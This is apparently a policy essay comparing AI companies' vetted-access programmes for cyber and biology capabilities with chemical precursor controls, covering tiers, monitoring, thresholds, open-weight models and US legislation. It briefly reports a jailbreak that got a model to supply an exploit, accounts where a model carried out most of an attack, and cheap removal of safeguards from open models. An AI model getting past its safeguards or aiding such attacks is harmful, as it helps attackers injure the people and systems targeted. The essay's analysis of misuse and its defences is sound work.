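Individuals who want Defense Access need a paid account and a physical government photo ID, such as a passport or driving licence, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. All applicants describe their security work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days.

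Red Team Access requires much more evidence. An established testing firm needs one credential in its own name, such as a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a client reference or similar document from the past year. Anthropic prefers sources that its reviewers can check independently, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

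This is a better check than American rules require of acid exporters, who may rely on documents from the buyer. It works partly because security firms have a public record of credits, certificates and conference talks, while a jeweller who tests gold with nitric acid has no comparable record.

Freelancers have the most trouble getting access. An individual can get only the lowest tier from Anthropic, and OpenAI does not take individual applications for Daybreak Red. Someone who tests clients' systems alone would have to register a firm and earn one of the accepted credentials. This is understandable, because a lone tester is hard to tell from a lone criminal, but much of the burden falls on honest freelancers.

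OpenAI also ties the tiers to how capable the model is. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, for example, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its normal safeguards unless the organisation has Daybreak Red. Organisations need a separate, additional approval to use the specialised GPT-6 Cyber model.

### How many people get in

Anthropic limits an organisation to 75 approved users in Red Team Access and 25 in Specialized Access. If an organisation using Anthropic's developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until the organisation is back within the limit. Colombia's quotas instead limit how much acid a company handles. Limiting the number of users makes more sense for AI, because a security firm knows how many testers it employs but can't easily predict how much they will use the model.

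The programmes have grown quickly. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had access in April 2026 to Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's restricted Mythos models, because the company considered it too dangerous to release widely. In June, SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reported that 150 more were joining. By October, any paying subscriber could apply for a tier that includes Mythos models.

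OpenAI widened access earlier, expanding in April from a small pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4 Cyber*. Neither company appears to publish how many applicants it turns down, so outsiders can't tell whether the checks exclude many people or few.

Anthropic went from a hand-picked list to an application form in six months. That may be reasonable if its monitoring has improved or defenders need the tools urgently. It also shows how easily a company can loosen a check that no law requires. The American list of destinations for acid exports, by contrast, has probably stayed the same for about 30 years.

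### What happens after approval

Anthropic forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, extortion and election interference in every tier, even for approved customers. It also requires most approved customers to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. An organisation that already has an exemption from data retention can keep that exemption in the programme, but only for internal work.

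With OpenAI's Daybreak, the looser settings are off until an administrator enables them and the user switches them on for a request. Some blocks remain even in Daybreak Red.

Companies also worry about stolen or shared accounts. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to run background checks, use devices that the organisation controls and have phishing-resistant logins. From 15 December 2026 it will require such logins for Defense Access too. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models handle risky biology questions, lists weaknesses that include credential sharing and the difficulty of verifying a user's intent as well as their identity. Better logins don't verify intent, so companies have to judge it from how people use the model.

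Customers have few rights if Anthropic refuses or withdraws access. It can narrow or withdraw access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can try again after seven days, but there is no mention of an appeal in the programme's rules. By contrast, in EU countries that license private purchases of battery acid, a buyer can appeal against a refusal.

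### Biology

The rules are stricter in biology, where an institution usually has to apply. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use the company's ordinary models for legitimate life-sciences work. The applicant must prove their identity, affiliation and authority to act for the organisation, and the research must fit the organisation's mission.

The customer also attests that it has channels for reporting misconduct, controls against insiders, and a named person who watches for insider threats and oversees the access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse or unauthorised access, the same limit the EU sets for reporting thefts of explosives precursors. A false statement on the form is a breach of contract. The form works like an end-use declaration for acid, except that OpenAI enforces it instead of the state.

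OpenAI also offers GPT-Rosalind, a family of models built for life-sciences research, in two tiers. The Discovery tier covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. The Research tier covers frontier biology and includes stronger models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, laboratories at American universities can apply through their lead scientist, but approval of one laboratory does not extend to the rest of the university.

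OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the Research tier. Research users have passed a further review, so OpenAI presumably trusts them more. But they also have stronger models, so a dishonest insider could do more harm. I would expect the closest monitoring of the most capable models, however thorough the initial vetting.

Anthropic has been slower to open up access for biology. *Expanding support for scientists* explains that the company's Fable models block professional biology and drug-development questions, which leaves most researchers in those fields with the weaker Opus models. Anthropic is working with the US government on a programme that gives life-sciences professionals access to Mythos-class models, and has enrolled the first participants. Like the lists of watched chemicals, each programme responds to one feared misuse, and approval for cybersecurity doesn't extend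 to biology.

### Wrongful refusals and failures

Both companies admit that their safeguards can hinder legitimate work. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Anthropic warns that even approved security professionals may find allowed work blocked. Its Red Team reviews were running past their two-week target because of high demand. Colombia's justice ministry can take much longer, three months, to decide on an acid certificate.

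Safeguards can also fail to block dangerous requests. Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, provide an exploit. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the jailbreak led to a US export-control directive against Anthropic's models. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any hacking ability unique to Mythos, and released a version of Fable 5 with a better filter.

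The government lifted the restrictions after some weeks, though Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American organisations, according to ERP Today's *life sciences AI*. So the government intervened because of a weakness in the public model, not because a vetted customer was dishonest.

The other notable failures involve scientists. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counted five such cases and pointed out that the company acted voluntarily, without legal guardrails. A check only of whether the users were scientists would probably have passed all of them, but the company judged them by how they used the model.

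### Know Your Scientist

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for vetting biology users. It covers biological design tools, which are AI systems that predict or design proteins and genetic sequences, and borrows from anti-money-laundering rules for banks.

Vetted-access schemes would check users because nobody can reliably check the output. A design tool produces a sequence, and current science often cannot predict whether that sequence would be harmful. Software can compare it with known pathogens, but this misses genuinely new designs. Drug regulators have the same problem with designer precursors. Keyword filters are also unreliable because users can get round them.

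The proposal has three tiers:

1. **Institutions vouch for researchers.** A scientist applies through a university, hospital, company or government laboratory, which confirms who they are and what they want the tool for. The tool's host decides which institutions to trust and demands more of them for riskier tools. It also refuses anyone on government sanctions and terrorism lists, or with a conviction under biological weapons laws.
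2. **Software screens the output.** If a sequence resembles a pathogen, the system flags it and a person compares it with the declared purpose.
3. **The host watches for patterns over time.** Repeated flags or use that doesn't fit the stated research add up until they trigger a review. A person, not the software, decides whether to suspend access.

In the second tier, for example, the system would flag a researcher developing an influenza vaccine who generates sequences resembling viral proteins, but a reviewer would let the work continue. If the user had claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes, the reviewer would escalate the case. Output screening is too weak to determine what is dangerous, but it can show that a user's work doesn't match their stated purpose. An acid seller also checks whether a customer's order fits its trade, but the seller sees only the order, while the host of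 an AI tool sees the work itself.

Feldman and colleagues rely mainly on the threat of losing access. An institution that keeps vouching for bad users could lose access for everyone it employs. Hosts would also share a list of the people and institutions they had excluded, so that nobody on it could move to another provider. Members of the Australia Group tell each other about refused chemical exports for the same reason.

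The scheme needs no new law, though American research funders could make it a condition of grants. One precedent is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls work with dangerous pathogens. Under that program, the government decides which agents to regulate and who may never handle them, and registered laboratories control day-to-day access.

The strongest part of the proposal is that it moves the judgement to an institution such as a university, which can find out whether a researcher has a laboratory and a project much more easily than a software company can. Under European export rules, authorities similarly ask the importing country whether a buyer is real.

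### Independent researchers and compromised institutions

Researchers without an institution would need one to sponsor them. The sponsor would vet the person and supervise the work, and any misuse would damage its reputation. A university would gain little from sponsoring a stranger and could lose a good deal, so many would probably refuse. Feldman and colleagues treat a refusal as a further sign of risk, which seems unfair to me, since it may only mean that the university had never heard of the applicant.

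Their defence is that most designs have no practical effect until someone tests them in a laboratory, and laboratory access already requires an affiliation or a formal collaboration. This is fair for most biologists, but less so for people who only write software or analyse data.

Institutions can also be dishonest or careless. Feldman and colleagues accept that a state with enough resources could set up a front institution, as Syria used front companies to obtain chemicals, and that a genuine employee could misuse the tools so slowly and carefully that monitoring might not detect it. *BioTIER* adds that oversight varies from place to place, so one university's approval may mean much less than another's.

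The proposal leaves appeals and review times to whoever runs the system. The shared exclusion list makes this gap more serious, because a person whom one company wrongly excludes could lose access to every major tool at once, with no one specifically responsible for correcting the mistake.

Feldman and colleagues point out that banks check everyone and payments still go through. But checks against financial crime cost American firms an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, and universities would bear much of the equivalent cost of vetting access to AI models. Vetting also can't cover open-weight models, so Feldman and colleagues want developers to keep these tools closed.

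### When the customer is not the user

Many people use a model through another company's product, such as a coding assistant or a security service. The model's developer may know only the company that built the product. American chemical exporters had this problem in Colombia, where importers resold solvents to buyers the exporters had never heard of.

OpenAI mostly prohibits customers from passing on their access. Daybreak customers may not resell access, build it into a product or share it with outside users, and OpenAI sends firms with external customers to a separate partner programme. Similarly, approved staff may use GPT-Rosalind only for internal work.

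Anthropic allows some outside use, but each product or service needs its own approval. In a "managed service", a security firm's staff use Claude to do work for a client, who receives only finished results that the staff have reviewed. A "constrained product" lets customers use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model freely.

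The acid trade has always made a sensible distinction between selling products made with acid and reselling the acid itself. A steelworks buys hydrochloric acid and sells clean steel, and nobody needs to check the steel's buyers because the risk comes from passing on the acid. An AI product that returns a finished security report is like the steel, while one that gives customers an open text box is closer to reselling acid.

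When a customer uses Claude through a cloud company, Anthropic can vet the customer directly by having it link its cloud account to an Anthropic account. But the cloud company must also support the monitoring. Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting access to AI models, does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so for now Anthropic offers the programme there only to organisations with a data retention exemption.

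Developers could also cover intermediaries with a "Know Your Vendor" check. They would establish who each vendor is, what it sells and how it checks its customers, and would cut off vendors whose checks are inadequate. There are far fewer vendors than users, so this would take less work than checking every user. A similar American proposal in 2024 would have made cloud companies responsible for their foreign resellers.

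The weakness is that a vendor earns money from the customers it is supposed to turn away. A developer can partly make up for this because it processes every request from the vendor's customers, while a chemical supplier never sees what a distributor's customers do. But if thousands of people share one vendor's account, the developer can't tell whether ten worrying requests came from ten people or from one. Monitoring over time, the third tier in *Know Your Scientist*, would require the vendor to attach a consistent label to each user.

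### The law in December 2026

No American state appears to require a licence to use an AI model or to sell access to one. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are the main state laws on the most advanced models, and they are aimed at the models' developers rather than their customers.

The federal government already influences who gets access, even though there is no licensing law. The export-control directive against Anthropic took effect without a new act of Congress. Officials also help review every application for Anthropic's Specialized Access, though the company does not explain how much say they have. By contrast, a Colombian decree sets out the requirements and the deadline for acid certificates.

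The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. It would require independent evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. It would license these evaluators, but not users. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the bill would also override state laws that govern frontier AI, with exceptions for child safety and some other subjects.

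Anthropic has been circulating a rival draft, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft also relies on outside evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves. AI companies could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), an evaluator who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours after finishing the assessment to report it.

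The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public.

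Under American acid rules, by contrast, the DEA can suspend a shipment on its own evidence, and the exporter asks for a hearing afterwards. It is reasonable to argue that AI should be treated differently, because suspending a shipment affects one buyer, while blocking a model affects every customer at once. Anthropic's users spent weeks without Fable 5, which strengthens the case for going to court first and probably helps explain why the company wants that.

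But the standard of proof looks very high. Dutch officials had two warnings about glycol and Syria but did not refuse any sales, because they wanted more concrete evidence. A department with similarly vague intelligence about an AI model would have little chance of convincing a judge that a disaster was imminent.

Safety advocates criticised the draft heavily. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft directs the court to consider the harm from blocking a model, but not the harm from leaving it on sale. A judge deciding whether a risk is imminent would presumably consider that harm anyway, though the wording still favours leaving the model on sale. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects that evaluators without standards to meet would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER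 Act on companies' own security and on models that escape control.

Anthropic has said that the part overriding state law was "not precise enough", and Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the draft. The leaked draft gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define what counts as a safe model. Neither bill appears to require companies to check their customers, so if either passed unchanged, the vetting programmes would remain voluntary until Congress acted again.

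## Whether a threshold can tell misuse from ordinary use

Anthropic and OpenAI vet only the customers who ask for certain capabilities. A licensing law could screen every user, or every user above some threshold. How well that would work depends mostly on how rare misusers are. Nobody knows how rare they are, but invented figures can show why it matters.

### Rare misusers and false alarms

Suppose an AI service has a billion users, of whom 1,000 intend serious harm. Its screen flags 90 per cent of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones, which would be impressive accuracy for detecting intentions. The screen would flag 900 malicious users and about 10 million honest ones.

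Now suppose the company uses the same screen only on people who apply for one narrow capability, such as help testing the security of computer systems. Of 100,000 applicants, 100 are malicious. The screen catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 999 honest applicants.

| Illustrative figures | Every user | Applicants for one capability |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Malicious people | 1,000 | 100 |
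| Malicious people caught | 900 | 90 |
| Honest people flagged | About 10 million | 999 |
| Chance that a flagged person is malicious | About 1 in 11,000 | About 1 in 12 |

The bottom row comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. With M for malicious and F for flagged, it is:

$$P(M \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(F \mid M)\,P(M) + P(F \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

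Across the whole user base, the share of flagged people who are misusers is (0.9 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.999999), or about 0.009 per cent. Among applicants, it is (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999), or about 8.3 per cent.

In both cases, the screen flags 90 per cent of malicious people and 1 per cent of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that someone is malicious by 90. Among all users, where one in a million is malicious, that raises the chance to only about 90 in a million. For a flag to be as reliable among all users as among applicants, the screen could wrongly flag only one honest user in 100,000, a thousandth of its current rate.

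If a reviewer spent an hour on each flagged person, reviewing the flagged applicants would take one employee about half a year. Reviewing those flagged in the whole user base would take about 5,000 employees a full year, and nearly everyone they investigated would be innocent.

A company could reduce the false alarms by screening in stages, with a simple check on everyone and closer checks on those it flags. After three rounds with the same error rates, 729 malicious users and about 1,000 honest ones would still be flagged, so about 42 per cent of the flagged users would be malicious. But this assumes that the three checks make unrelated mistakes. If a computer security teacher's questions trigger one filter, they will probably trigger the next.

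The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the company responds. When Anthropic passes a flagged Fable 5 request to a weaker model, an honest user only gets a worse answer, but being refused an account would do that user much more harm. A general licence for AI would therefore apply a severe penalty to the population in which misusers are rarest.

Restricting a narrow capability stops only people who apply for it. If 100 of the 1,000 malicious users apply, the other 900 are never checked and can do whatever the public model allows. The restriction is worth having only if the worst harms require that capability. Eleven out of every 12 people it flags would still be honest, so refused applicants need a way to appeal.

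### How little a large order of acid reveals

Misuse is an even smaller share of the acid trade. The world produces roughly 225 million tonnes of sulfuric acid a year. Seizure totals for the acids are hard to find, so suppose that police worldwide seize 10,000 tonnes a year, more than 70 times the weight of potassium permanganate that Colombia seized in 2023. That would be one tonne in every 22,500 produced. Even if police found only a tenth of the diverted acid, more than 99.9 per cent of all sulfuric acid would still go to lawful users.

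The United Nations (2025) reported figures for drug chemicals in general. Governments monitored about 5 billion litres of controlled precursors in international trade in a year, and a system for sharing alerts helped keep about 500,000 litres out of illegal hands, or one litre for every 10,000 monitored. For chemicals measured by weight, governments monitored 32,000 tons and the system helped stop nearly 2,600 tons, or about one ton for every 12. These ratios are rough, because the alerts also cover chemicals that are not under international control. But a large gap between liquids and solids is plausible, since the liquids include the acids and common solvents.

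A threshold on order size does little to identify diverted acid. Fertilizer plants, mines and steelworks place most of the large orders, so a large order may even be safer than a small one. The DEA assumed this when it exempted bulk deliveries of hydrogen chloride gas.

A small order of some chemicals can be much stronger evidence of misuse than a large order of acid. In 2025, governments stopped three tons of a fentanyl precursor, enough for up to 1.6 billion doses according to UN News (2026). A single railcar of acid weighs many times as much. Because the precursor has so few lawful buyers, it is roughly comparable to the narrow AI capability in the example.

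False alarms also take up officials' attention. According to INCB slides, governments send 30,000 to 35,000 pre-export notifications a year, and the receiving authorities have viewed 85 per cent of the roughly 500,000 sent since 2006. About 75,000 have therefore gone unread, even though these notices cover only a small part of the world's chemical trade.

### How much use misuse takes

The amount of acid a drug laboratory has at least limits how much of the drug it can make, and so how much harm it can do. A short exchange with an AI, however, can do more harm than millions of routine requests. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on cases the company found between December 2025 and August 2026, describes both extremes.

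In one case, somebody used Claude to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The proposed research was on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, escape the immune system, which matters both to people who want to weaken a virus and to people who want to make one more dangerous. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A volume threshold might have flagged the reseller, but no sensible threshold would flag a person for an hour's use.

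Another researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on bird flu. Anthropic estimates that this person got limited help, mostly clerical, because its safeguards had confined the work to its weakest models. The longer conversation seems to have been less useful than the shorter one. The model and the subject of the request were better guides than the number of messages.

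The company chose which cases to publish, and it describes them as notable, not typical. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm, and writing a grant application is far from building a weapon. It also withholds the names of the scientists' institutions, so outsiders cannot check its account.

Quantity is a better guide when the harm comes from doing something many times. One app studio used Claude to run fake personas on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, the personas sent about 2.36 million messages and talked to at least 25,000 people. A few such messages would have done little damage, so a limit on volume would have reduced the harm. But an honest company's customer-service chatbot might send just as many messages.

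Hacking falls somewhere in between. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking over the year to March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the person's apparent intent and skill, how much the model could contribute, and the actual or possible damage. They then counted how many of the attack techniques in a public catalogue each person used.

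The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27), explaining about 7 per cent of the variation in scores. The account with the maximum score used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. It stood out because its operators had set Claude up to carry out most of an attack by itself, with people making only the main decisions.

The study measures the variety of techniques rather than the number of requests, so it is only indirect evidence about volume. The researchers also designed the score themselves. Anthropic had already banned every account in the sample, so the results cannot show how to tell a criminal from an honest security tester.

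### Splitting orders and adding them up

Any threshold gives a dishonest buyer a reason to split a large order into several small ones. A cumulative threshold, such as the American monthly limit for acid exports, is the usual remedy, but it works only if the purchases are known to come from the same person.

AI companies often lack that knowledge. Anthropic says that in several campaigns, Chinese companies used large numbers of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. Dividing the totals it reports by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of how ordinary each account could look.

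| Company that Anthropic blames | Accounts | Exchanges with Claude | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million a day at the peak | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 273 | About 771,000 in 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 in 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | About 6 |

These averages assume that every account was active throughout, which is unlikely. But most people who use a chatbot at work probably exceed six exchanges on a busy day, and a programmer using an AI coding assistant may exceed several hundred. A daily limit low enough to catch the least active of the accounts behind these averages would flag a large share of honest users. Anthropic says it instead tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and act against all the accounts together.

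How well a threshold detects misuse also depends on the period over which purchases are counted. The INCB reports that Indian investigators followed up a case involving 50 kilograms of pseudoephedrine and uncovered about 3,500 kilograms sent in 45 shipments over three years. That is little more than one shipment a month, so a monthly total would seldom have included more than two. A yearly total would have been about 1,200 kilograms, but honest buyers' totals also grow over a year, so the threshold would have to be higher.

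A regulator could instead compare each buyer with its own past. Romania's stated need for ephedrine, which methamphetamine producers also use, rose from one ton in 2021 to more than eight in 2022. The INCB thinks a single company, which supplied a criminal group, may have caused the increase. After police broke up the group, Romania reduced its stated need to zero.

The jump was a clear warning in hindsight, but Romania's government had reported the higher figure as lawful demand, so anyone who checked shipments against it would have found them in order. Such a comparison would be even less reliable for AI, because an honest start-up's use can easily grow eightfold in a year.

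In November 2026, Anthropic began public testing of a tool for spotting misuse spread over many requests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). It is for business customers whose conversations Anthropic has agreed not to keep, and the data stays in the customer's own cloud storage. The tool is close to a cumulative threshold, except that it looks at what the requests amount to when taken together. It should help an honest firm catch a rogue employee or a thief using its account, but it is less clear how much it would help if the firm itself were dishonest.

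### How thresholds age

A gallon of sulfuric acid can do as much harm today as it could in 1992, so a threshold in gallons does not need regular revision. A threshold on spending or computing for AI does, because the same money buys more every year.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost had fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a project that needs $100,000 worth of AI use today would cost about $7,700 after one year and $590 after two.

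Suppose a regulator requires a check on customers who spend more than $100,000 on computing, because a particular kind of cyberattack costs about that much. Within a year, an attacker could do the same work for less than a tenth of that. The regulator could lower the threshold to $7,700 and then to $590, but by then it would cover a great many small businesses. If the threshold stayed at $100,000, the amount of work someone could do without a check would grow 13-fold each year.

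A threshold on usage, such as the number of requests, would not drift with prices as a spending threshold does. But honest customers buy more as prices fall, so more of them would cross it every year.

The decline is also fastest at the beginning. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of matching a newly reached score falls about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Regulators are most likely to set a threshold just after a worrying capability appears, which is when the threshold will go out of date fastest.

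Normal rule-making is slow compared with the fall in AI costs. The EU's latest controls on designer precursors took about seven months to apply. At the average rate, the cost of a given AI capability would fall more than fourfold in that time.

Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a 5- to 10-fold decline a year, which would leave the $100,000 project costing between $1,000 and $4,000 after two years. Test scores are also an imperfect measure of what people do with AI, as Roodman and Bye acknowledge. A real cyberattack involves failed attempts and human effort, whose costs may fall more slowly. But even at the lowest of these rates, a threshold would need revising at least once a year.

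Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the leading models. A spending threshold would not apply to someone running such a model at home, because no company sees that use. A threshold on a leading model may therefore work for only a year or less, but it can still be useful if defenders use the time to repair the flaws that an attacker would exploit.

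A threshold based on what a model can do, like the concentration limits in explosives law, would not drift as prices fall.

### Which signals remain informative

If size reveals little, sellers need other evidence. Bayes' rule also shows how strong that evidence has to be. Suppose a company has three independent warning signs, each ten times as common among malicious users as among honest ones. If a user shows all three, the odds that the user is malicious rise by a factor of 1,000. In the general user base, that raises the chance from one in a million to about one in 1,000. Among the applicants for a narrow capability, it raises it from one in 1,000 to about one in two.

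Destination is a useful sign of misuse in the chemical trade, largely because officials in the destination country can check the buyer. In May 2024, Kenya objected to a shipment of 500 kilograms of pseudoephedrine from India because the importer had no permit, the INCB reports. It was a tiny part of the nearly 1,700 tons notified worldwide that year, so its size would not have attracted attention.

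For AI, location is easier to hide and is often weaker evidence of misuse. Anthropic does not offer Claude in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries, it found about 35 research projects, most of which appeared to be ordinary civilian science. When Anthropic sees signs that an account is in an unsupported country, it can ask the user to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This is a reasonable response to a weak signal because an honest user can clear up the suspicion.

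The type of buyer is a better guide, since a real laboratory or security firm has a lawful reason to make requests that would be odd coming from anyone else. But real firms can be dishonest too. Authorities in India arrested the director of a medicine company on charges of diverting 475 kilograms of pseudoephedrine, an ingredient that such companies routinely buy. Criminals can also use an honest customer's account. In one of Anthropic's hacking cases, they spent about three weeks using an AI access key stolen from a company, and a check on the company itself would have found nothing wrong.

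A mismatch between a customer's stated business and its actual behavior seems more informative than either alone. In May 2026, Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application about making the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The applicants appeared to be civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. That discrepancy and the subject of the application led Anthropic to investigate further, and it found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer Claude.

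The dating-app studio's misuse also showed in a mismatch, because the studio promised human conversation while Claude wrote the messages. Nobody could see this from a single exchange, since Claude's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-playing service. Someone had to compare the app's advertising with its use of the model. An AI company with millions of business customers could have staff do that for only a few of them, or would have to trust software to do it.

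Patterns of use come closest to showing what someone is trying to do. Guru and colleagues found that the best single marker of a high-risk account was asking for help moving to other computers inside a network the user had already entered. The 54 accounts that did this had an average risk score of 56, against 47 for the whole sample. The difference is modest, and professional testers do the same thing with their clients' permission. The pattern is therefore much more useful when a company knows which customers are testers, as it does for those in its vetting programme.

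A company can look for patterns only in records that it keeps. The platform behind the chikungunya request used a service under which Anthropic retained no conversations, so the content could not be reviewed later. Many honest businesses want the same arrangement to protect trade secrets or patients' records. Anthropic now argues that safe access to its strongest biology capabilities requires some data retention, along with evidence about the account and the institution behind it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in running such programmes, but its cases support the argument, because in several of them the individual requests looked like ordinary science.

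## Where the comparison between acids and AI fails, and where AI is easier to control

An AI company can look for patterns of misuse only while customers run the model on the company's computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it unobserved, so customer checks don't restrict access to those models. However, AI companies have much more control over the models they run themselves than any acid supplier has over its acid.

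### Copying

Acid controls get many chances to work because a cocaine laboratory that runs out of acid has to get more. A supplier who has been fooled once can refuse the next order, and police can stop the next truck.

Someone who wants a model needs to download it only once. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, a common compressed format, the model would fit on a portable hard drive. Running it takes more equipment, but one server with eight Nvidia H100 chips has enough memory. Eight chips are about 1 per cent of the roughly 760 H100s at which the American rule on remote access starts to apply.

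A control on an open-weight model therefore has to work before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, because it considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners could use the model in the meantime. The delay was about as long as the 15 days' notice American exporters give before shipping acid to a new customer. But if DEA misses something in those 15 days, it can still stop the next shipment, whereas Z.ai could do nothing more once people had copies.

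AI is harder than acid to control by destination, even when the model stays on its developer's computers. A customer in another country can use the model without any goods crossing a border, so customs has no shipment to hold, and often no local official knows the customer.

### A supply without sellers

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published the results of a seven-month investigation into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The report concentrates on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen worry mostly about American dependence on China, but their findings also show how little information a customer check would have.

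Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Both companies said they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer and had paid none of them, whereas a steelworks could hardly use acid on that scale without a supplier knowing.

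The chairmen add that a company can rename a downloaded model and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include an "AI bill of materials" and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These measures might reveal what a power company is running, but a criminal would ignore them. The chairmen also want an American open-weight programme, which could reduce dependence on China but would add to the supply of models that no seller controls.

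Criminals already seem to be using this supply. Over a few days in September and October 2026, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The chairmen cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool powered by a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer. They also estimate that removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

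Such models can cost very little to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the price of a long run on a simulated company network. The run cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The DeepSeek model did not get as far as the others, but no spending threshold could catch someone who needs to spend so little.

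### How far open models trail

Open-weight models would matter less if they were years behind the best closed ones, but they are only months behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap grows each day until a better open model comes out. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its developer released the parameters in early November.

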